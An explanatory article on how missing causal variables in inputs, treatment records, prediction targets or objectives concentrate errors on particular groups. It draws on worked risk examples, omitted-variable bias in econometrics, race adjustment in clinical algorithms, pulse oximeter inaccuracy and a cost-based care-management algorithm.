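# How Missing Causal Variables Concentrate the Errors of AI Systems

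## How a missing cause concentrates error

A prediction model uses recorded facts to estimate an outcome that is not yet known. A hospital may use age, diagnoses and past visits to estimate a patient's risk of readmission, and a lender may use income and earlier loans to estimate the risk of default. Developers fit the model to past cases with known outcomes and usually judge it by its average accuracy on new cases. Their data almost never include every cause of the outcome. If a missing variable matters a great deal for a few people and hardly at all for the rest, the model can be accurate on average but consistently err in the same direction for those few.

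The problem extends beyond risk scores, because developers also train AI systems on human ratings, records of earlier decisions and numerical objectives, any of which can leave out something that matters for some people. Researchers have proposed measuring the missing variable, correcting the quantity the model predicts, accounting for past treatment and human judgement, protecting groups without finding the cause, and revising the objective. The underlying arithmetic is much the same in each case.

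Let Y stand for the outcome, X for the inputs that the model receives and Z for a further cause of Y. Z is an *omitted cause* if it affects the outcome but is absent from the inputs, from the records of people's treatment, from the target that the model predicts or from the objective that a system optimises. The *residual* is the true value minus the predicted value. A positive residual means that the model predicted too low, and Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, accordingly treat it as a measure of underestimation. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted and observed rates among people who receive the same prediction. Of all the patients to whom a calibrated model assigns a risk of 20%, roughly a fifth should turn out to have the outcome, to adapt the example that Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) give in *Where Is a Prediction Model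 Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*

### A worked example

Suppose that 10% of adults have a heart condition, Z, that appears in no database. In a given year, 60% of them go into hospital, compared with 20% of everyone else. A model with no information about Z can do no better than predict the population average for every adult, 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24. The model is calibrated because it predicts 0.24 for everyone and 24% of them go into hospital. But its prediction is 0.36 too low for people with the condition and 0.04 too high for the rest. The two errors cancel in the average because 0.1 × 0.36 equals 0.9 × 0.04.

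This is *concentrated error*, which means error whose average is far from zero in an identifiable group, even if it is near zero overall. A related term, *slice*, means a set of cases with something in common on which a model's error rate is unusually high. Error becomes more lopsided as the missing cause becomes rarer. If only 1% of adults had the condition, the same kind of model would predict 0.204 for everyone, which is 0.396 too low for adults with the condition and 0.004 too high for the rest.

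Now suppose the model has an input that partly reveals the condition. A quarter of adults report breathlessness (X = 1), and 30% of them have the condition, compared with 3.3% of the rest. Breathlessness itself does not affect admissions. The best prediction is the average risk among people who gave the same answer: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32 for adults who report breathlessness, and 0.213 for everyone else.

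| Breathless (X) | Condition (Z) | Share of adults | True risk | Prediction | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% | 0.60 | 0.320 | +0.280 |
| Yes | No | 17.5% | 0.20 | 0.320 | −0.120 |
| No | Yes | 2.5% | 0.60 | 0.213 | +0.387 |
| No | No | 72.5% | 0.20 | 0.213 | −0.013 |

The new model is more accurate overall, and both of its predictions are calibrated, but its estimates are worse for two groups. It overestimates risk by 0.12 for breathless people without the condition, up from 0.04. It underestimates risk by 0.387 for people with the condition who are not breathless, up from 0.36, because it predicts a lower risk when the symptom is absent. An imperfect stand-in for Z moves some of the error onto people for whom it does not match Z.

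### The general result

Nothing in this pattern depends on the particular numbers. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, define the bias that comes from omitting Z as

bias(x, z) = E[Y | X = x, Z = z] − E[Y | X = x],

where E[Y | …] is the average outcome among people who share the stated values. It is the average residual, for people with those values, of the best model that uses X alone.

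Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, work out the form of that model when effects add up, that is, when

E[Y | X, Z] = β₀ + f_X(X) + f_Z(Z).

Here β₀ is the population average, f_X(X) is the contribution of the inputs and f_Z(Z) that of the omitted cause, and each contribution averages zero over the population. Their Theorem 1 states that the function of X with the lowest mean squared error is, apart from the constant β₀,

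f_X(X) + E[f_Z(Z) | X].

The proof starts from the fact that the predictor with the lowest mean squared error is the conditional average E[Y | X]. Averaging the additive equation over people who share a value of X leaves β₀ and f_X(X) unchanged and replaces f_Z(Z) with its average among those people. The fitted effect of the inputs therefore includes whatever part of the omitted effect they can predict. In the example, f_X is zero, and f_Z is 0.36 with the condition and −0.04 without it. The average of f_Z among breathless people is 0.3 × 0.36 − 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.08, and adding β₀ = 0.24 gives a prediction of 0.32.

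Pfeuffer and colleagues illustrate the effect with brain scans. Sex correlates with alcohol misuse because of social factors, and a neural network can often infer sex from a scan. Such a network assigns a higher probability of misuse to any brain that looks male, whether or not it shows changes related to the disorder. Their remedy adds the covariate, in this case sex, to the network's last layer, which is possible only if someone recorded it.

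Subtracting the prediction from the truth gives the average residual for people with particular values of X and Z:

f_Z(Z) − E[f_Z(Z) | X].

The two terms cancel when averaged over everyone with the same X, so the residual is zero on average at every value of X and in every group defined from X. This limits some remedies. *Multicalibration* means calibration within every group in a large class of groups computable from the inputs. The best model from X already has that property, so checking for it cannot expose the remaining error. *Worst-group training*, which minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss instead of the average loss, is limited too because it needs some way to identify that group.

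Averaging over people with the same Z gives a different answer, because f_Z(Z) stays in full while the term subtracted from it only approximates it. Over the population, the average product of the residual and f_Z(Z) is E[Var(f_Z(Z) | X)], the variation in the omitted effect that remains among people with identical inputs. This is positive unless X completely determines the omitted effect. The residuals are then positively correlated with the omitted effect, so predictions tend to be too low for people whose risk Z raises and too high for those whose risk it lowers. In the example, people with the condition have an average residual of 0.307 even after the model has used breathlessness.

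The error can also appear in groups that people record. Suppose half of the adults in one district have the condition. The district's true average risk is then 0.4, so the model that predicts 0.24 for everyone is 0.16 too low on average there, even though nobody in the district has been diagnosed. The experiments in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) fit this account. When group membership helped predict the outcome even after accounting for X, models without it were miscalibrated for the groups. Models that received group membership as an input were calibrated in all cases.

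### Omitted-variable bias in econometrics

Economists call a closely related result *omitted-variable bias*. They are usually concerned with a coefficient, the estimated effect of one variable on another, rather than the error for a particular person. Stoker (1983), in *Omitted Variable Bias and Cross Section Regression*, credits the econometrician Henri Theil with developing and popularising the formula for this bias in work from 1957 and 1971.

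The classic application is to wages. In Griliches (1977), *Estimating the Returns to Schooling*, the log of earnings y depends on years of schooling S and on ability A, so that y = α + βS + γA + u, with u for everything else. A researcher who has no measure of ability and regresses earnings on schooling alone obtains, on average,

β + γ · cov(A, S) / var(S).

The added term is the effect of ability multiplied by the slope of ability on schooling. It is the linear counterpart of E[f_Z(Z) | X]. If abler people stay in school longer and ability raises earnings, the estimated effect of schooling includes part of the effect of ability. Ability is then a *confounder*, a variable that affects both an input (or a past decision) and the outcome.

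Griliches tried to correct for the missing variable by adding an IQ score to the equation, using data on 1,362 young American men. With age held constant, the score lowered the coefficient on a year of schooling from 0.022 to 0.014. With work experience held constant instead, the coefficient fell from 0.065 to 0.059. The absolute bias is similar in the two versions, but as a share of the coefficient it is about four times as large in the first. Griliches doubted that any such percentage would apply to other samples, and he also questioned whether an IQ score captures the "ability" that raises wages.

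*Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) extends the formula from linear regression to the flexible models of machine learning. It compares a "short" regression, which leaves out the unobserved variable, with a "long" one that includes it. The gap between their estimates depends on how much of the remaining variation in the treatment and in the outcome the omitted variable explains, and on how closely the two resulting errors correlate. Researchers cannot determine these quantities from data that lack the variable, so they choose upper limits that seem plausible and calculate a bound on the bias. This is a *sensitivity analysis*, a calculation of how strong an omitted cause would have to be to change a conclusion.

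### Error without a biased coefficient

In a linear regression, omitting a variable biases a coefficient only if the variable both affects the outcome and correlates with an included variable. For errors to concentrate, the omitted variable only has to affect the outcome. If Z is independent of X, then E[f_Z(Z) | X] is zero and Theorem 1 gives exactly f_X(X), the correct effect of the inputs. The average residual is then f_Z(Z), the whole omitted effect. Gruber and colleagues also stress that predictions can be biased even when X and Z are independent.

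One of Stoker's examples shows that a regression can estimate a coefficient accurately and still tend to err in the same direction for a particular group. Suppose an economist regresses families' food spending on their income, without data on gambling, which reduces food spending. If gambling is only weakly correlated with income, the income coefficient is about right, and Stoker rightly counts this as an argument for the coefficient's robustness. But anyone who used the equation to predict a particular family's food budget would still tend to guess too high for families that gamble.

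A treatment can depend on an omitted variable without the omission biasing the treatment's coefficient. Chernozhukov and colleagues give a case in which the treatment is D = U² and the outcome is Y = θD + U, where U is an unobserved variable with a standard normal distribution. U accounts for everything that the observed variables leave unexplained, but because U² and U are uncorrelated, omitting U leaves the estimate of θ unbiased. Two people with D = 4, one with U = 2 and the other with U = −2, receive the same prediction, 4θ, which is 2 too low for the first person and 2 too high for the second.

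Which failure matters depends on how the estimate is used. Griliches's early estimates of schooling's contribution to economic growth would still have held if the omitted variable was uncorrelated with schooling, or if its relation to schooling stayed the same in the forecast period. Griliches warned that studies that measured discrimination by the unexplained earnings gap between groups depended much more on the equation accounting for everything else that affects earnings.

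The result for independent variables depends on effects adding up on the scale of the outcome. Many classifiers add effects on the log-odds scale, where leaving out Z can shrink the estimated effect of X, as Pfeuffer and colleagues note. Suppose half of all people have Z, independently of X, and X raises the risk from 0.2 to 0.5 in people without Z and from 0.5 to 0.8 in people with it. The odds ratio for X is 4 in both groups. Over the whole population, the risk rises from 0.35 to 0.65, an odds ratio of about 3.4, even though there is no confounding. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. It changes the coefficient for X, though the best prediction from X still has residuals that average zero at each value of X but not at each value of Z.

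### Individual randomness and small samples

Even a model that had Z would make large errors about individuals, because 40% of people with the heart condition stay out of hospital and nothing in the example explains which ones. Unlike these errors, the error from omitting Z does not average out among people with the condition. Gruber and colleagues separate the two parts with the law of total variance. The variance of the outcome given X equals the average variance that would remain if Z were known, plus the average squared bias from omitting Z. For the model that predicts 0.24 for everyone, the sum is 0.168 + 0.0144 = 0.1824.

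The omitted cause therefore accounts for about 8% of the model's squared error. If a developer could add it, the overall score would improve only modestly, but the estimated risk for one adult in ten would rise from 0.24 to 0.6. Overall averages miss such cases because, as Modenesi and colleagues point out, concentrated errors barely change an average.

Whether variation counts as random or as the effect of an omitted cause, however, depends on which variables could have been included. Gruber and colleagues give the example of a die roll, which is random to an observer who knows nothing of the die's motion but predictable to one who has measured its position and every rotation. Similarly, the risk of 0.6 may itself be an average over people with mild and severe forms of the condition. Omitting a cause also distorts the model's stated uncertainty. The variance of the outcome is 0.24 among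 people with the condition and 0.16 among the rest, but the model uses 0.1824 for both, so it is overconfident about the same people whose risk it understates.

In a single table, errors from small samples can look like errors from a missing cause. In a group of ten people whose true risk is 0.24, the observed rate has a standard error of about 0.14, so even a perfect model will often appear to miss by 0.1 or more. This kind of error shrinks as cases accumulate, but the 0.36 error in the example does not, because that calculation already assumed exact knowledge of every average. In simulations with artificial images, Pfeuffer and colleagues found that networks without the confounder stayed biased as the training sample grew, and that the bias increased with the confounder's strength.

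Khani and Liang assume infinite data, which rules out the common explanation that a model does worse on a group because it saw less data about that group. They add the same random noise to everyone's inputs; omitting an input is the limiting case of infinite noise. In their example, the target equals the true feature, which averages 1 in one group and 4 in another group half as large. The model sees only a noisy version of the feature, so its fitted line is too flat. Its predictions average 1.27 for the larger group, which is 0.27 too high, and 3.45 for the smaller group, which is 0.55 too low. On real data, the gap in error between groups depended on how much the groups differ, as their formula implies. Adding noise or dropping features widened the gap in datasets on school grades and crime rates, where the groups have different averages, but not in a dataset on law students, where the averages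 are similar.

### Four places where a cause can be missing

So far Z has been missing from the inputs. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a causal diagram of decision-support systems that shows where else Z could be missing. The diagram contains the inputs, the context that only the human decision-maker sees, the decisions, the outcome that people care about, and the recorded proxy for that outcome.

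A missing *input* is often something a person on the spot knows but the database lacks, such as a test result a physician reads in real time or what a social worker hears over the telephone. The recorded outcome is still the right one, so someone who later learned Z could group the cases by it and see the error.

Missing *treatment records* cause errors because past treatment changed the outcomes. Suppose doctors recognise and treat the heart condition, reducing admissions among these patients from 60% to 15%. A model trained on these outcomes, with the condition but not the treatment as an input, would rank these patients as safer than everyone else. A well-known pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low-risk for the same reason. Missing treatment records can also distort evaluation. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) explains that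 a model that is well calibrated for untreated patients can appear to overestimate risk in a group that regularly receives effective treatment.

The *target* itself can leave something out when designers train a model to predict a recorded quantity, the *proxy target*, in place of what they want to know, the *true target*. Guerdan and colleagues list re-arrest as a proxy for recidivism and supervisors' reviews as a proxy for job performance. A systematic difference between proxy and true target is called *label bias*, and Gruber and colleagues show that a larger sample does not reduce the error that faulty labels cause. Human ratings have the same problem when they depend on *hidden context*, which is unrecorded facts about a rater or a situation that affect which answer is preferable.

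When a model predicts a proxy, the residual can mislead because an auditor normally computes it against that proxy. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a care-management algorithm that predicted the cost of care. According to Modenesi and colleagues, its score was approximately calibrated for costs across racial groups but understated the needs of Black patients, who incurred lower costs at the same level of illness. An audit against costs alone could not have found this understatement.

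Finally, a cause can be missing from the *objective*. A *proxy objective* includes only some of the things its designers care about. Guerdan and colleagues use the established term "omitted payoffs bias" for cases in which people weigh more than the predicted risk when they decide. For example, a system might assign clinic appointments to minimise the average wait, and its forecasts of waiting times may be accurate for every patient. If the objective contains no term for travel, the system will still send some patients without a car to a distant clinic to save a day's wait, and the difficulty this causes them will not appear in the forecast residuals.

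## The case for measuring the missing variable

If a model errs because nobody recorded a cause of the outcome, the most direct remedy is to record that cause. In the heart condition example, adding the diagnoses to the data would remove the concentrated error. Without them, no adjustment to the model would show a developer which adults are at higher risk.

Many methods for making models fairer constrain the model without changing the data, for example by requiring it to miss the same share of true cases in two groups. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) object that such constraints can reduce accuracy in fields like medicine, where errors do the most harm. Some methods equalise error by randomising predictions, which Chen and colleagues consider unethical when the prediction is a score of how ill a patient is. They argue that developers should first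 find out why the errors differ, and that the cause is often a lack of data.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen and colleagues split each group's average error into three parts. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new sample D of the same size. Let ŷ_D be the prediction that results for a person with inputs x in group a, ỹ the average of these predictions over all the samples, and y* the best prediction that anyone could make from x and a. For squared error, the parts are:

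- noise, E[(Y − y*)²], the error that even the best predictor would make;
- bias, (ỹ − y*)², the distance between the model's typical prediction and the best one;
- variance, E[(ŷ_D − ỹ)²], the scatter that comes from having one sample and not another.

Averaged over the people in a group, the three add up to the group's error, so the gap between two groups is

|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

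A similar formula holds for the rate of wrong classifications, except that variance can reduce this error, because where the typical prediction is wrong, predictions that differ from it can be right.

"Bias" has a narrower meaning here than in "omitted-variable bias". The effect of an omitted cause counts as noise, because y* is only the best prediction without that cause. In the heart example, the missing diagnosis adds 0.0144 to the squared error, and that amount counts as noise until someone records the diagnosis.

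Each part has its own remedy. A difference in bias suggests that the model is too simple for one of the groups, as when a straight line fits one group well but the other follows a curve. A more flexible model may help. A difference in variance usually means that one group has too few cases or more varied ones, and the developer should collect more cases from that group. If the noise differs, neither a better model nor more cases will close the gap, so the developer has to measure more variables.

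Chen and colleagues also prove that when noise differs between groups, a model without further information can equalise their errors only by having more bias or variance than the best predictor. The best predictor has no bias or variance, so the gap between its errors for the two groups equals the difference in noise, and only a difference in bias or variance can offset it. Suppose a hospital has recorded the heart condition for everyone. The best model then has a squared error of 0.24 among adults with the condition and 0.16 among the rest. To equalise the two, a developer would have to worsen the model's predictions for the second group, for instance by estimating their risk at 0.48 when it is 0.2.

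In the same example, the average residual is zero in both groups once the diagnosis is recorded. Squared error still differs between them, but only because outcomes vary more at a risk of 0.6 than at a risk of 0.2. This limits the method, because a difference in the size of errors is weak evidence of an omitted cause. The direction of the errors is stronger evidence than their size.

The parts are also hard to tell apart in practice. Developers can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data, but noise and bias both depend on y*, which nobody knows. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) makes the same point about experiments on fair classification: without the best possible classifier, researchers often cannot estimate either part directly. Chen and colleagues instead fit a curve to the error as the number of training cases n grows,

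error(n) = αn^(−β) + δ,

where δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. It combines noise with whatever bias the model cannot shed, and they warn that it is difficult to estimate from samples of ordinary size.

### Income, mortality and book reviews

In their first case study, Chen and colleagues used census records of 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Their random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, did not use gender as an input. It missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. It also wrongly classed 11.1% of the lower-earning men as high earners, compared with 3.3% of the lower-earning women.

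Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap between men and women in missed high earners by 40%. By extrapolation, unlimited data would shrink that gap to about 4 percentage points, but the gap in false alarms would stay at about 8 points. All three noise estimates were higher for men. By one estimate, even the best possible classifier would misclassify 10% to 19% of men but only 4% to 7% of women.

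To find out which variables to add, they looked for clusters of people in which the error rates for women and men differed most. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. The gap may be wider among managers because the recorded variables explain their pay better for men than for women. If so, a finer classification of managerial jobs might help.

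The second study used notes that staff wrote during the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict hospital deaths among 25,879 patients in Boston. Error rates differed among five ethnic groups, even between Black and Hispanic patients, whose death rates were similar (10.9% and 10.3%). More training data narrowed some of the gaps. But among patients whose notes mostly concerned cancer, the error rate ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those recorded as "Other", and more cases seemed unlikely to help. Chen and colleagues recommended collecting laboratory results and fuller patient histories for this group.

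In the book-review experiment, by contrast, the gap in error came from a shortage of cases rather than of variables. The researchers used 13,244 Goodreads reviews to predict each reviewer's rating from the text. The mean squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men, but only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. When the researchers added reviews of women's books and held the number for men's books fixed, the error for women's books fell well below the error for men's. Adding more features to the model lowered the overall error but did not change the gap.

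Their fitted curves also put the remaining error for both groups at about 0.001, which would mean that the text determines the rating almost exactly. That is hard to believe, and it shows how unreliable the extrapolations are. The studies provide stronger evidence for collecting more cases than for collecting more variables. Chen and colleagues added cases and saw gaps shrink, but they inferred the value of new variables from where the errors clustered, without collecting any.

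Omitting a variable can also make a model harder to inspect. Developers often explain a complex model's prediction by fitting a simple model that imitates the complex one on similar cases. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that leaving out a variable that affects the outcome widened the gap between groups in how closely the simple model matched the complex one. The effect was stronger for neural networks than for linear models. A developer who uses such explanations to look for the missing variable may therefore get less accurate explanations for one of the groups.

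### How equal noise produces unequal error

A model can make larger errors on one group even if that group's data are no worse than anyone else's. Khani and Liang show this for noise that is equal across groups. Their proof assumes that the outcome depends exactly on a person's true features z, through y = βᵀz + α, but that the model receives only x = z + u. The noise u averages zero and is independent of the features and the group. Exam scores fit these assumptions if luck affects every student's score equally and the outcome depends only on what the student knows.

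Let Σ_z and Σ_u be the covariance matrices of the features and the noise. With unlimited data, linear regression gives the coefficients

β̂ = (Σ_z + Σ_u)⁻¹Σ_z β = β − Λβ, where Λ = (Σ_z + Σ_u)⁻¹Σ_u.

With a single feature, Λ is the share of the variance in x that is noise, and the fitted slope is too shallow by that share. The intercept becomes α + (Λβ)ᵀE[z], which keeps the overall average correct. Subtracting the prediction from the true value leaves

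y − ŷ = (Λβ)ᵀ(z − E[z]) − β̂ᵀu.

The last term averages zero in every group, so the average residual of a group with mean features μ_g is (Λβ)ᵀ(μ_g − E[z]). Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives the result:

gap in mean residual = |(Λβ)ᵀΔμ|,

where Δμ is the difference between the groups' mean features. The regression discounts everyone's measurements in the same proportion, which moves predictions towards the overall average. A group far from that average loses the most.

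In Khani and Liang's example, where the outcome equals a single feature with group means of 1 and 4, the feature's variance is 0.5 in the first group and 1 in the second. The noise has variance 1. Their results follow only if the group with mean 1 is twice as common as the group with mean 4, although they describe the reverse. The overall mean is then 2. The variance within groups averages 2/3 and the variance between them is 2, so the total variance is 8/3. The slope is (8/3) / (8/3 + 1) = 8/11, and the intercept is 3/11 × 2 = 6/11.

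The mean residuals are therefore 1 − 14/11 = −3/11 for the larger group and 4 − 38/11 = +6/11 for the smaller. The gap between them, 9/11, is Λ (3/11) times the difference between the group means (3). The smaller group has the larger residual because the overall mean is closer to the larger group's mean. The smaller group's mean squared error is also higher, by about 0.26.

As the noise variance grows without limit, which is equivalent to omitting the feature, Λ approaches 1 and the model's prediction for everyone approaches the overall average of 2. The gap grows from 9/11 to 3, the entire difference between the groups.

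Khani and Liang conclude that neither more data nor a separate model for each group solves the problem. They suggest measuring the same feature repeatedly to estimate the noise and correct for it. In the example, averaging four independent measurements would cut the noise variance to a quarter and the gap from 0.82 to about 0.26. If the errors are independent, this is an argument for spending money on better measurements of the same people rather than on data from more people.

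### Group membership as a substitute

An easier option is to give the model each person's group. The regression can then fit a separate intercept for each group, which makes the average residual zero in both groups. In the example, the only variance left besides the noise is the 2/3 within groups, so the noise share rises to 1 / (2/3 + 1) = 3/5. The slope falls from 8/11 to 2/5, and being in the group with mean 4 adds 3/5 × 3 = 9/5 to the prediction.

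Suppose two people, one from each group, both have a true feature of 2.5. On average the model predicts 1.6 for the person from the group with mean 1 and 3.4 for the other, although the right answer is 2.5 for both. The difference of 1.8 is more than twice the gap of 9/11 that the group variable removed. The group variable still improves predictions overall, reducing the mean squared error from 0.73 to 0.40, because group membership gives information about the feature that the model measures badly. But the model now gives less weight to a person's own measurement and more to the group's average.

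Khani and Liang saw signs of the same trade-off in real data. In datasets where the groups had different means, the weight on group membership grew as they added noise to the other inputs. They also show that including the group variable can preserve an old difference between groups. Once two groups have the same average features, a model without the variable has no gap in mean residual, but a model with it, trained on a mixture of old and new data, still does. That gap is roughly proportional to the old data's share of the mixture, so it shrinks only as new data accumulate. How models with fuller inputs perform in new populations more generally is a separate empirical question.

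### Race in clinical algorithms

Doctors and researchers face this choice when they decide whether a clinical algorithm should use a patient's race, which is called race adjustment. The argument for it is strongest where one group's records are worse. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines the ten-year risk of colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Family history is a known risk factor, but a database includes it only if patients know it and clinicians ask about it.

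Black participants developed the cancer slightly more often than White participants (1.5% against 1.3%), yet fewer reported a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%) and more did not know whether they had one (7.2% against 4.4%). A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants but made no detectable difference among Black participants. Uneven recording is a plausible reason, since a Black participant with no reported history may well have an affected relative. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* gives evidence that uneven recording is widespread, because the availability and detail of family history in the records of 522,105 primary care patients differed by sex, race and ethnicity, and preferred language.

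Zink and colleagues then compared two models. The first left out race, so it had to use a single compromise weight for family history, a 26% increase in the odds, for everyone. It underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. The second model included race and let the effect of family history vary by race, which made it better calibrated for both groups. Black participants made up 74.4% of the people it placed in the higher-risk half, compared with 66.1% under the first model, so removing race could have led to fewer Black patients being offered screening.

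The gain in ranking patients was much smaller. Given one randomly chosen person who developed cancer and one who did not, the probability that the model scored the first higher rose from 0.606 to 0.613. This is about what one would expect of a substitute variable. Race can correct the average for Black participants without a reported history, but only better family histories could distinguish those whose relatives had cancer from those whose relatives did not.

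Race stands for more than uneven recording in this model. Among participants with no reported history, Black participants had 38% higher odds of cancer. Zink and colleagues attribute this to several likely causes, including differences in screening, access to care and environment. Their findings on family history held up when they added education, income and insurance to the model, and when they coded family history in other ways.

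The case against race adjustment draws on the harm it has done. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* recounts how a standard formula for estimating kidney function raised Black patients' results by about 16%, based on a conjecture that Black Americans had more of the blood marker creatinine because they had more muscle. The correction made their kidneys appear healthier than they were, which delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. Even if the conjecture had been right on average, the formula applied the same multiplier to every Black patient, using race as a stand-in for muscle, which doctors could have measured in each patient. US kidney specialists have since adopted a formula without race.

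Zink and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They write that some adjustments rest on dubious data or racist beliefs, and that readers have mistaken social differences for biological ones. They add that race can fail to improve predictions if the model overfits or predicts a biased target, and an extra input can do harm when the target is incomplete. Whether to include race depends on the algorithm. In the cancer model, race made up for a known weakness in the records and brought predictions closer to observed cancer rates. But the kidney formula rested on an untested explanation and kept patients from care. In both cases, a direct measurement would be better than race.

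### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by passing light through a fingertip, and skin pigmentation can affect the reading. Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood tests in a 2020 *New England Journal of Medicine* study. When the device read 92% to 96%, the true value was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. Such overestimates are dangerous because they hide a patient's need for oxygen.

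The error also passes into any model that uses the reading. Khani and Liang extend their result to noise that does not average zero, and the gap in mean residual becomes

|(β̂ − β)ᵀΔμ_z + β̂ᵀΔμ_u|,

where Δμ_z is the difference in the groups' true features and Δμ_u is the difference in their average measurement error. The second term remains even if the groups have the same true oxygen levels. Repeated readings would not remove it, since each reading would err in the same direction. A developer would need a measure of pigmentation, a better sensor or a blood test.

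Race is again an imperfect substitute for skin pigmentation, which varies widely within any racial group. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that pigmentation could affect the accuracy of pulse oximeters, as could poor circulation, skin thickness, skin temperature, tobacco use and nail polish. In 2022, it funded two studies that measured pigmentation objectively alongside oxygen levels, according to the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page.

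Regulators have been slow to require the relevant tests. The first reports of the problem appeared nearly 40 years ago, according to Michael Lipnick and colleagues, cited in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. In 2013 the FDA recommended, but did not require, that manufacturers test pulse oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. Researchers at Johns Hopkins later searched the agency's clearance summaries for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them, up from 4.1% before the recommendation.

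In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on how manufacturers should test and label oximeters for medical use. Some existing devices may already meet the new criteria. Undark (2025) reports that their manufacturers could submit performance data for review within 30 days, and that the agency proposed to publish a list of the devices that had gone through this review. Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare* notes that the draft does not cover oximeters sold for general wellness or sport without FDA review. Lipnick and colleagues welcomed the draft but warned that it could cause unintended harm if it was not refined.

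The FDA had still not completed the guidance in the autumn of 2026. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it only as "under construction". Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the plan for fiscal 2027, published on 1 October 2026, moved the final version up to the second tier of priorities. The FDA intends to publish documents in that tier if resources permit. Even the final version would contain only non-binding recommendations.

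## The case that the prediction target is incomplete

A model can have every relevant input and still fail people if it predicts the wrong quantity. Hospitals want to know who is ill, but their databases hold bills, diagnoses and test results. Courts want to know who will commit another offence, but they see only arrests and convictions. Some researchers think the most harmful omissions lie in this gap between the proxy and the true target. Better inputs may not close the gap and can even widen it, because a model that predicts the proxy more accurately also reproduces its faults more closely.

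Pulse oximeters estimate the right quantity, blood oxygen, but are inaccurate for some patients. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) report in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organisations that want to audit their algorithms, that they find algorithms aimed at the wrong quantity far more often than they find this kind of error. The organisations they studied had chosen to work with them, so their experience is weak evidence of how common wrong targets are elsewhere.

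### The care-management algorithm

The best-documented case is a care-management algorithm that predicted cost. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

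Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained one such tool's scores, inputs and target, and patients' later health records. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

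Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. The researchers calculated from earlier trials and long-term studies that the gap in blood pressure alone implied a 7.6% difference in mortality, and that the gap in blood sugar implied a 30% difference.

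To see how much the disparity affected enrolment, the researchers simulated a programme without it. They swapped healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation measures the size of the disparity using illness recorded in the year that the score was meant to predict. A model without that year's data could not be expected to match the result.

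### Access to care as the missing cause

The algorithm predicted a patient's total medical spending in the coming year, and its scores were about equally well calibrated for costs among Black and White patients. At the median score, subsequent costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients.

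The target left out access to care, which affects how much a health system spends on a patient but not how much care the patient needs. Insured patients may still lack transport, childcare or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to mistrust and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to White doctors.

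Suppose each chronic condition leads to $5,000 of spending when a patient has good access to care and $4,000 when access is poor. A perfect model of spending gives a score of $20,000 to both a patient with four conditions and good access and a patient with five conditions and poor access, with a residual of zero for each. If the hospital reads the score as a measure of need, it treats the second patient as if they had only four conditions.

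Recording the missing cause would have removed the error in the heart condition example, but it would not do so here. A cost model that received a direct measure of access would predict spending better, but its scores would still rank people with poor access too low. The care-management algorithm already had indirect information about access, since past spending and procedures partly reflect it. The error also extends beyond the groups the researchers compared. A White patient who lives far from a clinic may receive too low a score for the same reason.

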